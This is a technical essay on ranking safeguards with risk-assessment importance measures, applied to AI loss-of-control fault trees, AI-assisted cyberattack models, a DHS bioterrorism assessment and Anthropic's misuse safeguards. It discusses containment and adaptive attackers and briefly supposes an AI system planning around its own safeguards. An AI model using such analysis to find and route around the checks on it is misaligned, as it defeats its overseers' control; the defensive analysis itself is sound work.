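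Suppose the valve in the pump example has a failure probability of 0.01, made up of 0.006 for sticking and 0.004 for a worker closing it by mistake. Each alternative still has a RAW of 33.6, because either one stops the water, but the valve's FV of 0.33 splits into 0.20 and 0.13.

Each of the four measures changes under at least one of the three kinds of splitting. As long as the total risk stays the same, the analyst can still recover the safeguard's original FV by setting the failures of all its parts to impossible together, and its original RAW by setting them all to certain. For separate copies, another option is the differential importance measure, which adds up over groups. NEI's rule of adding up the FVs and taking the highest RAW suits a reactor component's failure modes, which are alternatives. For the two steps of a theft, it would double the FV and miss most of the RAW.

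### How much detail the evidence can support

Baum and colleagues thought that more detail would be better at that early stage, because specific questions are easier to study than the whole catastrophe, though they accepted that too much could overwhelm experts. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' 2026 paper doubted that complex models are justified when evidence is sparse, noisy or biased, because detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make results depend heavily on poorly grounded assumptions. Coarser models may be more stable and easier to interpret.

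On numbers alone, Barrett and Baum's tree supports the sceptics. The full tree, with the first version of the goal-safety branch, has 50 basic events, which form 1,225 pairs whose failures might be related. The six main conditions form only 15 pairs.

Detail can also bias the total when experts fall back on a default number. If nobody knows how likely brain emulation is, an expert might say 0.5. Giving 0.5 to each of its three steps instead lowers the total to 0.125. Splitting an event into alternatives raises the total. An expert who gives 0.1 to each of the ten ways for mathematical proof to fail has put the total at 65%, perhaps without meaning to.

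However, the detailed drawing exposed the doubtful containment gate and the two "AND/OR?" gates. An analyst can use a detailed tree to find uncertain gates like these and a coarser one to rank safeguards. Jackson and colleagues list criteria for choosing the level of detail as a topic for future research, including when added complexity makes a model less robust.

### One agreed tree or several

The main argument for agreeing on one tree is that it makes results comparable. A cut-off for FV means little if each developer decides what counts as an event, because a developer could bring any safeguard below the cut-off by splitting it into copies. Jackson and colleagues say that comparing results is itself a problem when groups model the same scenario with different structures. They also expect thresholds fixed in advance to need simpler, more repeatable models. Cybersecurity analysts already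 share a catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK, but nothing equivalent exists for loss of control.

The workshop nevertheless leaned towards using several models, partly because a model built to decide whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguards work best, and partly because differences between models reveal which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on ranking may be more useful for decisions than accurate totals. Two models could disagree widely about expected damage and still agree that one safeguard is worth more than another.

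Combining the models is harder than comparing them. Climate scientists and epidemiologists use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it is likely to predict. Nobody can check models of loss of control against outcomes, as weather forecasters can with theirs, so the weights would be guesses. The more pessimistic tree would also dominate the pooled result. With equal weights for Baum and colleagues' 25% and the preprint's 12.4%, the pooled FV would be 82% for safe goals and 71% for containment, counting sandboxing as its counterpart. Compute controls would fall to 15%, mainly because Barrett and Baum's tree has no such event.

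A safer approach is to rank safeguards within each tree and look for those that rank high in every tree. Safe goals do, tying for first in one tree and ranking first in the other. Containment does only if it includes compute controls. This agreement is modest evidence, because both trees come from the same literature on existential risk from AI and could share its blind spots. Access control cannot be compared across the trees because one tree leaves out misuse. An analyst should record that as a gap in the tree instead of a score of zero.

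Some workshop participants liked the approach of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on independently built models to present an overall assessment. They also noted that its consensus process had left it open to pressure from governments that preferred cautious estimates. AI developers would have similar reasons to press for low figures. An assessment body could limit this pressure by seeking agreement only on the definitions of events, so that "containment" means the same thing in every tree, and publishing each tree's ranking separately. A developer that wanted a safeguard to look less important would then have to defend a different tree in public.

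## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack with uncertain inputs

Redrawing the loss-of-control tree changed the ranking of safeguards, and uncertainty about the probabilities can change a ranking even when the tree stays the same. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, in which most inputs are ranges instead of single numbers. Cyberattacks happen every day, so some inputs come from records, which the loss-of-control models did not have. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, count the approach as one of two leading proposals for modelling AI risk.

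### How SaferAI chose the scenarios

Murray and colleagues listed types of attacker, target and attack, and graded attackers from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most important operations of the most capable states). To choose which combinations to model, they kept those that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates and those in which they expected AI to make little difference.

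| Scenario | Attacker | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | OC1 | small and medium firms |
| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | organizations with sensitive data |
| Stealing and selling access | OC2 | small and medium firms |
| Denial of service | OC3 | banks, retailers, telecoms |
| Ransomware, small target | OC3 | firms with 75 to 250 employees |
| Ransomware, large target | OC3 | large companies |
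| Sabotage, small target | OC4 | regional electricity utility |
| Sabotage, large target | OC4 | multi-state electricity utility |
| Espionage | OC5 | defence contractors |

The two ransomware models are meant to test whether AI helps attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets, as are the two sabotage models. The evidence that it does was weak for ransomware and mixed for sabotage.

Murray and colleagues chose the nine scenarios by judgement, so their models leave out the risk from any scenario they didn't choose. They also picked scenarios in which they expected AI to raise the risk, which affects their finding that it did so in seven of the nine.

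### From stages to a yearly loss

MITRE ATT&CK, the shared catalogue of attackers' methods, groups them into 14 "tactics", which are in effect the stages of an attack. Murray and colleagues considered drawing a full attack tree for a typical company network but decided against it because no single network is typical, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities.

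Each model is a chain of the stages at which failure would stop the attack. Experts estimate the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before, so the stages need not be independent. If an attacker has to repeat a stage, one probability covers all the attempts.

A stage can include alternative methods. If an attacker can try two methods with chances of success of 0.3 and 0.5, an OR gate gives 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.65. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for attackers who have time for only one method, in which case the chance cannot exceed 0.5.

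The expected yearly damage is then the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues publish the full calculation for ransomware against small firms. They set the two preparatory stages to 100% and estimate the other nine as follows, assuming attackers get no real help from AI.

| Stage | Most likely | 5th to 95th percentile |
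|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60% to 90% |

The most likely values multiply to a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. The model has 10 gangs of about ten people. Each gang makes 200 attempts a year, which gives 128 successful attacks in total. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Victims also pay a ransom about 30% of the time, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 per successful attack. Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million per successful attack and get 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

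Multiplying the most likely values tends to underestimate the expected loss, because several ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it. The number of gangs, for example, has a most likely value of 10 but ranges from 1 to 40. Murray and colleagues estimate the average of such quantities as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, which gives 13.5 gangs if 1 and 40 are the limits. Applying this formula to every input raises the estimated yearly damage to about $160 million.

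### Estimates from benchmark scores

To model the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked how each input would change if attackers had a system that could solve a given benchmark task. They took the tasks from Cybench, which has 40 in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each input, the experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time assuming that the AI could solve that task and all easier ones.

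Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware model. For each of the 50 combinations of ten inputs and five tasks, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. There would have been more combinations if the researchers had asked about stages whose chance of success was already 85% or more. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

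Repeating that for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. They also ran this procedure on the ransomware model to compare the two methods.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. For each draw, it picked one expert at random and sampled every input from that expert's ranges. This produced a distribution of yearly damage for each scenario and level of AI.

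The benchmarks are only loosely related to some parts of the crimes being modeled. For instance, the estimates of how often victims pay depend on Cybench, but neither benchmark tests negotiation with a victim. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Which factors drove the increase

The next table applies the language model's published estimates to the small-firm ransomware model. "AI of late 2025" means a system that solves the hardest tasks AI could solve in October 2025, when the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The last column is for an AI that solves every task. Each figure is the most likely value, with the four stages that the researchers did not ask about held constant.

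| Factor | No AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Product, per year | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

FV cannot rank these factors, since every step in a chain has an FV of 1. Murray and colleagues instead used Shapley values, a game theory method that divides a total among contributors by averaging over every order in which they could be added. They applied it to the logarithm of the risk, which turns the product of the factors into a sum, so the order makes no difference. Each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase, so a factor that quadruples gets twice the credit of one that doubles.

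With the values in the table, the chance of success accounts for 57% of the increase from the AI of late 2025, followed by the number of gangs (21%), damage (13%) and attempts (8%). For the AI that solves every task, the chance of success accounts for 44% and the number of gangs for 34%. Murray and colleagues used averages, so their shares differ.

The stage that contributes most to the higher chance of success also changes, from Execution with the AI of late 2025 (41% of the gain) to Initial Access with the stronger AI (33%). Part of this change may be noise, because the most likely value for Execution falls slightly with the stronger AI, from 61% to 60%, and a more capable AI should help at least as much.

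No factor was the main driver in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any of them. AI helped more with Execution, Impact and Initial Access than with the other stages, though not consistently. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest relative increase from the AI of late 2025.

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell when attackers used that AI. One reason, given in the language model's explanation, was that such tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The other was that the language model's narrow ranges lowered the averages. For example, if the best guess for the number of attackers stays at 10 but the range shrinks from 1–40 to 5–15, the average under the formula above falls from 13.5 to 10, a drop of 26%.

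A real campaign also casts doubt on the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations. The group may not have been at the OC5 level, but AI does not seem to have held it back.

None of the models includes an AI developer's safeguards, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI. They suggest multiplying the product by the probability that attackers get that access. But attackers without access can still attack without AI, so this probability should multiply only the increase in damage due to AI. If half of the attackers were denied access to the AI that solves every task, the damage would be about $330 million a year (104 + 0.5 × 451), whereas halving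 the whole product would give $278 million. Access to AI would therefore have an FV of 81%, not 100%.

### Where people and language models differed

The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were sometimes as much as 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, sometimes more than ten times the model's. A few very high human estimates pulled the human average above the middle half of the distribution.

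This difference affects the ranking of factors as well as the total. If the 70% gap applied only to the number of gangs, the human experts would put that number at 59 instead of 17.7 for the strongest AI. The number of gangs would then account for 62% of the increase and the chance of success for 25%, reversing their order. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on the language model alone, so the finding that attempts per attacker never matter most could result from its low estimates for quantities.

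The human estimates also had flaws. One expert gave a value for an AI-assisted input that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as a cautious person would. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, averaging 0.38, so some of them were probably overconfident.

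### Rankings that change from draw to draw

Analysts usually calculate importance measures from one value per input, often the average. When they do not know the right values (epistemic uncertainty), the ranking from the averages can differ from the ranking in many of the simulated draws, which is a form of rank reversal.

Suppose a chain includes two stages, X and Y. The chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 at X, and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 at Y. The averages are 0.25 and 0.35, so X is harder on average and ranks first on both Birnbaum importance and RAW. But the ranges overlap between 0.2 and 0.4, so X could be the easier stage.

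The possible values of X and Y form a square with an area of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The order reverses where Y is above 0.2 and below X, which is a triangle with an area of 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02. If the two values are independent, the order reverses in 0.02 / 0.09, or 22%, of draws.

When X is the easier stage, contrary to expectation, the gap averages about 7 percentage points, compared with 15 points when Y is. Someone who always treated X as the bottleneck to protect would be wrong more than a fifth of the time, but rarely by much.

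The 22% also depends on how well the ranges reflect the experts' uncertainty. If overconfident experts gave ranges half as wide around the same averages, the order would reverse in only 6% of draws. An analyst would then report a firm ranking that the experts' knowledge did not support.

To remedy this, the analyst can rank the events again in every draw and report a distribution of ranks for each event, such as "first in 46% of draws, second in 25%", or just the probability of being first. Modarres and Agarwal raised the issue of probabilistic uncertainty in importance rankings in 1996. Baraldi, Zio and Compare (2009) proposed a way to rank components when their importance is uncertain. A natural test is the probability that one component's importance exceeds another's.

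The small-firm ransomware model shows how much this can matter. The values in the table below come from triangular distributions that run from the published 5th percentile to the 95th and peak at the most likely value, with the nine stages drawn independently.

| Stage | Most likely chance of success | Probability of being the tightest constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 46% |
| Initial Access | 60% | 28% |
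| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 20% |
| The other six stages together | 65% to 90% | 6% |

In more than half of the draws, another stage is harder for the attacker than Execution. A ranking from single values would still put Execution first, and a company using it might spend its whole budget there. The top three stages are clearly separate from the rest, and a defender can rely on that grouping.

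Toppila and Salo have worked on a stricter approach that uses intervals and makes no assumption about which values inside them are more likely. One event then outranks another only if it does so for every combination of values. X and Y would remain unranked because their ranges overlap. The published ranges determine the order of only one of the 36 pairs among the nine ransomware stages, showing that Lateral Movement (50% to 80%) is at least as hard as Command and Control (80% to 100%). Intervals avoid false precision, but ranges this wide give a defender almost no basis for choosing which stage to prioritize.

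Murray and colleagues publish distributions for the total risk, but they use averages to calculate each factor's share of the increase. Their simulated draws could also give a distribution for each factor's rank, without new estimates from experts.

### Drawing estimates from the same source together

The simulation takes all its inputs from one expert at a time because people who are optimistic about one input tend to be optimistic about others. Mixing answers from different experts can also create rankings that none of them believes.

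Suppose Ana thinks the chances of success at X and Y are 0.2 and 0.3, while Ben thinks they are 0.4 and 0.6. Both think X is harder. If the program draws X and Y separately, a quarter of the draws combine Ben's 0.4 for X with Ana's 0.3 for Y, which makes Y look harder. Drawing both answers from the same person avoids this false reversal.

Mixing also distorts the total. If Ana expects 5 attackers with a 5% chance of success and Ben expects 20 attackers with a 20% chance, the products are 0.25 and 4, which average about 2.1. Drawing the two inputs separately adds two combinations whose product is 1, which lowers the average to about 1.6 and halves the chance of the highest result. The loss-of-control preprint drew every input independently, which is mostly why its interval was so narrow.

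The same problem arises when several estimates rely on one uncertain fact, which for X and Y could be how well a typical small firm defends itself. If that fact moved both probabilities up and down by the same amount, Y would always be 0.1 above X, so the order would never reverse. If a high value for one always came with a low value for the other, the order would reverse in a third of draws. The averages are the same in all these cases, so an analyst cannot use them to tell which case applies.

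In the ransomware model, the number of attempts and the chance of success should move in opposite directions. One of the model's estimates for the number of attempts started from police and industry records, which suggest three or four successful attacks per gang member per year. Murray and colleagues assumed a success rate of about 10% and estimated 350 attempts per gang. With the model's own rate of 6.4%, the same records would imply about 550. Drawing the two inputs independently would often pair a low success rate with a low number of attempts, which contradicts the records.

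A check on the total has the same limitation. Scaling up the gangs' ransom income to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in payments recorded for 2024. This supports the product of attempts, success and ransom but not the individual estimates, so it cannot confirm a ranking among them.

Some inputs should move in the same direction. Recovery costs and ransom payments both come largely from surveys by the security company Sophos, which asked firms about their most serious attack. If that question inflated the answers, it probably did so for both. In the model, the range for the expected ransom reaches $400,000 and the range for recovery costs starts at $300,000, so independent draws would sometimes rank the ransom higher. A shared error that scaled both would leave recovery costs first.

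Sampling from one expert at a time accounts for disagreement between experts, but not for a mistake they all share or for linked errors within one expert's answers. The analyst has to add those links, for example by sampling the quality of a firm's defences first and making the stages depend on it.

### Which input is worth learning

Unlike FV and RAW, uncertainty importance ranks inputs by how much learning their true values would narrow the range of the result. An input can rank high on one kind of measure and low on the other. If researchers established that X succeeds exactly 25% of the time, X could still be the tightest constraint, but its uncertainty importance would be zero.

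For the product of X and Y with their original ranges, learning X would remove 64% of the variance on average, and learning Y would remove 32%. The remaining 4% comes from the interaction between them. X matters more because its range is proportionally wider. Its highest value is four times its lowest, compared with two and a half times for Y.

Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far the whole distribution of the result shifts, on average, when one input becomes known. Across their scenarios, all four factors contributed similar amounts. The published ranges for the small-firm ransomware model without AI give a less even split. On a logarithmic scale, assuming independent inputs, roughly half of the variance comes from the number of gangs, a quarter from the chance of success, and the rest from attempts and damage.

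Counting the gangs would therefore narrow the estimate of yearly damage the most. A company deciding which stage to defend would instead need better evidence on the stages themselves, because the number of gangs multiplies every stage's effect equally. For example, if a study found that attackers succeeded at Execution 35% of the time, the probability that Execution was the tightest constraint would rise from 46% to 92%, whereas a finding of 70% would lower it to about 1%.

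## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and attackers who adapt

SaferAI's experts were unsure how many ransomware gangs existed, but their estimate did not affect the true number. The probability that attackers will choose one route over another is harder to handle because it can change when the defender acts on the estimate. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced this problem in 2006, when it applied the reactor engineers' method to bioterrorism and asked experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice.

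### A reactor method for terrorists' choices

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to guide US spending on defence. According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in January 2006 and published its report that October. The council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008) explains how the method worked.

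The contractor, Battelle, used an event tree. In slides that DHS (2008) attached to its reply to the council, Battelle called the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism generally straightforward, though it saw no role for fault trees. The event tree had 17 stages, with attackers making a choice at 12 and the US having a chance to detect or stop the attack at the other five. Experts gave a range of probabilities for every branch, including those for attackers' choices. For each of 28 biological agents, a program drew values from these ranges 500 times, multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the results with estimates of deaths.

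The main product was a ranking of the 28 agents. DHS scaled the expected deaths so that the agents' scores added up to one, which made each score the agent's share of the total risk, much like an FV. The scores were therefore relative, which is also a weakness of FV. The National Research Council pointed out that if better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, no score would change. DHS also left out the scaling factor, so readers could not calculate the expected deaths from the scores.

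Unlike an FV, an agent's score did not measure how much the risk would fall without that agent, because a group that cannot use one agent may use another.

### Why a choice differs from a failure

A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment and in 2008 advised the government not to base decisions on it until DHS had corrected it. Some of the faults were mathematical. For example, if a group has a 0.9 chance of getting past the authorities with each further attack, it will carry out 10 attacks on average before someone stops it. DHS's first formula gave 1.25, and its contractor's proposed replacement gave 91.

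The committee's main objection, which would stand even with the mathematics corrected, was that attackers adapt. Terrorists who see a new defence can pick another target or method, and the probability that experts gave for the original choice is then out of date. A pump, by contrast, does not fail more often because an operator has improved the valve next to it. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less effective than they had thought, the estimated deaths in the 2006 model would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. The committee wanted analysts to work out the attackers' choices from their goals and from what they can see of the defences, instead of asking experts for the probabilities.

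Five members of the committee added an argument that seems weaker. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008) say that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon. But dividing a threat into many scenarios makes each one unlikely without reducing the total, and DHS added up the scenarios for each agent. It is reasonable to assign small probabilities to a plan that the defender cannot see, but a problem arises if the analyst keeps them fixed while changing the defences.

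### Two routes and a broken promise

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Attackers can take route A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, or route B, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Based on past attempts, analysts estimate that 90% of future attempts will use A. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. Route A accounts for 0.54 of this, so its FV is 92%.

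The defender spends the whole budget on A and halves its success probability to 0.3. In the analysts' model, the risk falls to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32, a cut of 46%. But the attackers notice that A has become harder and move to B, so the risk actually falls only to 0.5, a cut of 15%.

Closing route A completely would work no better than halving it, because the attackers would leave it in either case. Closing route B would raise the risk slightly, from 0.59 to 0.60, because the few attackers who used B would move to the easier route.

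The model also understates the danger of neglecting B. If B's defences collapsed and every attempt there succeeded, the analysts would expect a risk of 0.64, which gives B a RAW of 1.08. Attackers who could see the collapse would all use B, raising the risk to 1 and B's RAW to 1 / 0.59, or 1.69.

### The defence of fixed probabilities

DHS commissioned a reply from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who made a similar case with three colleagues in a 2010 journal article, *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, whether it describes a terrorist or a machine. They recommend that analysts estimate the probabilities of attack under today's defences and estimate them again when a new defence is introduced. They also think experts can judge which of two kinds of attack is more likely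 more easily than they can give the absolute probability of either.

This answers the objection in principle. An analyst who reconsidered the two-route example after the defender had halved A would assign every attempt to B and get the correct 0.5. But the defender needs a new set of estimates for every option before choosing where to spend. By the council's count, the 2006 tree needed at least 5,448 different probabilities for each agent. Importance measures are calculated by changing one event and holding everything else fixed, so they include no new estimates.

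Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. According to DHS, five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two had reservations but wanted to add other methods while keeping these. The specialists were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, and they were judging a note written by the people polling them. The poll supports using PRA somewhere in the analysis, which the committee had not ruled out, but it provides little evidence about whether to hold attackers' choices fixed.

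### Attackers who know more than the analysts

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) responded to the 2010 article. Brown had served on the council's committee.

They start with an example in which attackers learn the defender's ranking. Experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attackers expect strong defences against the top two and expect the bottom two to fail, so they carry out the third. The ranking is then wrong because the attackers knew it. If the attackers are unsure of their chances, they might instead copy whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking then comes true, but only because the attackers followed it, and a random ranking would have come true in the same way.

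Another of their examples shows that keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. Attackers have the resources for only one of two plans, and both sides believe the first has a 0.3 probability of success and the second 0.6. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each. A conventional analysis predicts that attackers will choose the second plan, which implies that the defender should concentrate on it.

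However, the attackers may be able to find out before acting whether the second plan would work. If it would (a 60% chance), they carry it out. If not, they use the first plan, which still has a 30% chance of working. The expected deaths are as follows.

| Defence | Conventional forecast | Attackers can check the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on the second plan | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect partly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

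The better choice changes even though the experts' probabilities were correct given what they knew. If research could move the second plan's probability only to 0.4 or 0.8 and the first plan's only to 0.25 or 0.35, the attackers would choose the second plan whatever they learned, and the conventional advice would be right.

Brown and Cox also draw a conclusion that their numbers do not support. They say the defender's risk is lowest when attackers can check both plans, because attackers then call off attempts that would fail. In their example, there would be no attack 28% of the time, but the probability of a successful attack would be 0.72, compared with 0.6 when attackers can check nothing. Failed attempts do no harm in the example, so avoiding them does not reduce the risk.

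Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In another invented example, the defender sees only the bottom row of this table, while the attackers know all three.

| Attackers | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

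Type 2 is easier for both groups, and type 1 looks four times as dangerous only because the elite attackers mostly used it. The defender, seeing the higher success rate, strengthens the defences against type 1. If all attackers switched to type 2 and each group kept its current success rate with that type, the overall rate would rise from 29% to 49%. The figure for elite attackers comes from 11 attempts, so in practice even the attackers could not be sure of it. An AI developer's logs have the same limitation, because a jailbreak method with a low success rate may be weak or may have been tried only by beginners.

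Ezell suggested that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account when they estimate the probabilities. Brown and Cox answered that this may be worse than useless when the attackers know things that the analysts do not. They recommended listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad.

### Letting the defender move first

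The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) describes three ways to calculate attackers' choices: a decision tree, a game and an optimization model with three moves. In the optimization model, the defender invests, the attackers see the investments and choose the most damaging attack their resources allow, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) also assumes that terrorists can observe weaknesses in the defences. The council recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers, as a cheap way to find what the defender has overlooked, but says that red teaming does not show how to divide a budget.

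The first two moves are enough to solve the two-route example. Halving route A took 0.3 off its success probability. Suppose the same budget could take x off route A and y off route B, as long as x + y = 0.3. Attackers take the easier route, so the risk is the larger of 0.6 − x and 0.5 − y. If A is easier, the defender gains by moving money from B to A, and if B is easier, by moving it from A to B. The best plan is therefore the one in which neither route is easier:

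0.6 − x = 0.5 − y

Together with x + y = 0.3, this gives x = 0.2 and y = 0.1, and both routes succeed with probability 0.4.

| Spending | Route A | Route B | Risk if nobody switches | Risk if all take the easier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| All on A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Routes made equal | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last plan leaves less risk than spending everything on A against attackers who switch, but an analyst who uses fixed probabilities would reject it because it appears to leave more.

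Equalizing the routes also works when improvements are proportional. If the budget can either halve one route or be split so that the two reduction factors multiply to one half, the defender should bring both routes to about 0.39. Returns diminish quickly in either case. In the first version, the first 0.1 of reduction goes to A and lowers the risk by 0.1. Each further 0.1 has to be split between both routes, so it lowers the risk by only 0.05.

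If the defender cannot improve one route, misusers' chance of success cannot be pushed below what that route offers. Suppose they could turn to an open-weight model, which needs no failure at the company, and succeed with probability 0.45. The defender should then lower A and B to 0.45 and stop. That would use 0.2 of the 0.3 available, and using the remaining 0.1 would not reduce misusers' chance of success any further.

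The solution assumes that attackers care only about success. The National Research Council notes that if they have some other aim, the defender does better than the model predicts. For example, if attackers dislike route B enough to accept a 0.1 lower chance of success to avoid it, the defender can cut the chance of success on route A to 0.35 and leave it at 0.45 on route B without driving anyone to B. The defender should then make the routes equally attractive instead of equally likely to succeed.

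### The Anthropic tree with a misuser who chooses

The tree for Anthropic's safeguards added the probabilities of its three routes, which is right for a misuser who tries all of them. A misuser who knows the odds and tries only the best route would apply for vetted access, which has a 0.006 probability of success, and ignore ordinary accounts (0.003) and theft (0.002). The importance measures then change as follows, still leaving out the open-weight model.

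| Safeguard that fails | FV, all routes tried | FV, best route only | RAW, all routes tried | RAW, best route only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.82 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Vetting | 0.54 | 0.50 | 27.6 | 50 |
| Classifiers | 0.27 | 0 | 6.1 | 10 |
| Enforcement | 0.27 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Weight security | 0.18 | 0 | 91.6 | 167 |

Three safeguards have an FV of zero because the misuser never encounters them. Perfect classifiers would not help against someone who already prefers the vetted route. But if Anthropic switched the classifiers off, an ordinary account would succeed with probability 0.06, and the misuser would use that instead, making the risk ten times higher. RAW reflects this increase and ranks the five safeguards in the same order as before, so in this tree it is a safer guide than FV to which safeguards must not be removed.

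Real misusers probably fall between the two cases. Many could not pose as a biomedical organisation, however likely that route was to succeed, and some would try a second route after failing at the first.

### Where a fixed ranking still works

Reactor operators can rank valves by Fussell-Vesely (FV) importance because valve failures are accidents, which do not adapt to exploit the weakest part of the plant. The setting that disabled Anthropic's classifiers for contractors was also an accident of this kind. An AI system that planned around its safeguards would have to be treated as an attacker.

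A fixed ranking is also valid when attackers cannot see the defences. If the defender in the two-route example could halve A without anyone noticing, the risk would really fall to 0.32. Some AI safeguards are easier to hide than others. Attackers can tell when a classifier blocks a request, but they cannot see offline review until the company closes the account. Sentinel Bio relies on the same effect when it aims to keep it hard to tell which DNA suppliers screen their orders.

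Usually some attackers will notice the defender's changes and others will not. If a share s of those on route A switch to B after the defender halves A, the risk is 0.32 + 0.18s. The plan with equal routes leaves a risk of 0.40 whatever the attackers do, so it is better once s exceeds 44%. A developer trying to prevent AI misuse would most want to know this share, but its own records are a poor source for it. The developer can see that someone stopped using a blocked account, but not whether that person gave up, opened another account or moved to a competitor's model. Developers would have to compare records with each other to tell.

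Steps that every route requires, such as the stages in the chain for a biological attack, keep their importance when attackers adapt. If the defender halves the success probability of a step that routes A and B share, the routes' success probabilities drop to 0.3 and 0.25. Attackers gain nothing by switching routes, so the risk halves as predicted.

Attackers may still find a way around the step. In the DNA screening example, the screened and unscreened routes were equally likely to succeed when screening failed 8% of the time. If the attacker picks the better route, improving screening beyond that point would not lower the risk, and lowering it further would require closing the unscreened route.

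## Choosing several safeguards within a budget

The importance measures in the earlier cases give the effect of changing one event while the rest stay fixed, but a defender usually improves several safeguards. The combined effect of several improvements need not equal the sum of their separate effects, so the paired forecasts for DNA screening and model safeguards could not show what either would achieve alone. The most important safeguard may also be so expensive that buying two less important ones is better.

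### A lunar mission with every input changed

Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, measured how misleading it can be to consider effects separately. They used a PRA model developed for NASA of a crewed Moon mission with eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth. *Determining Interactions in PSA models*, a conference paper apparently about the same model, calls the mission hypothetical. The model has 150 fault trees and about 800 basic events. With a truncation threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the program kept about 4,446 cut sets, which left 393 inputs to study.

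Borgonovo and Smith raised all 393 probabilities within their ranges of uncertainty and asked which inputs accounted for the increase in risk. The inputs form about 10¹¹⁸ possible combinations, far too many to test, so they calculated two numbers for each input:

- The separate effect is the increase in risk when only that input goes up.
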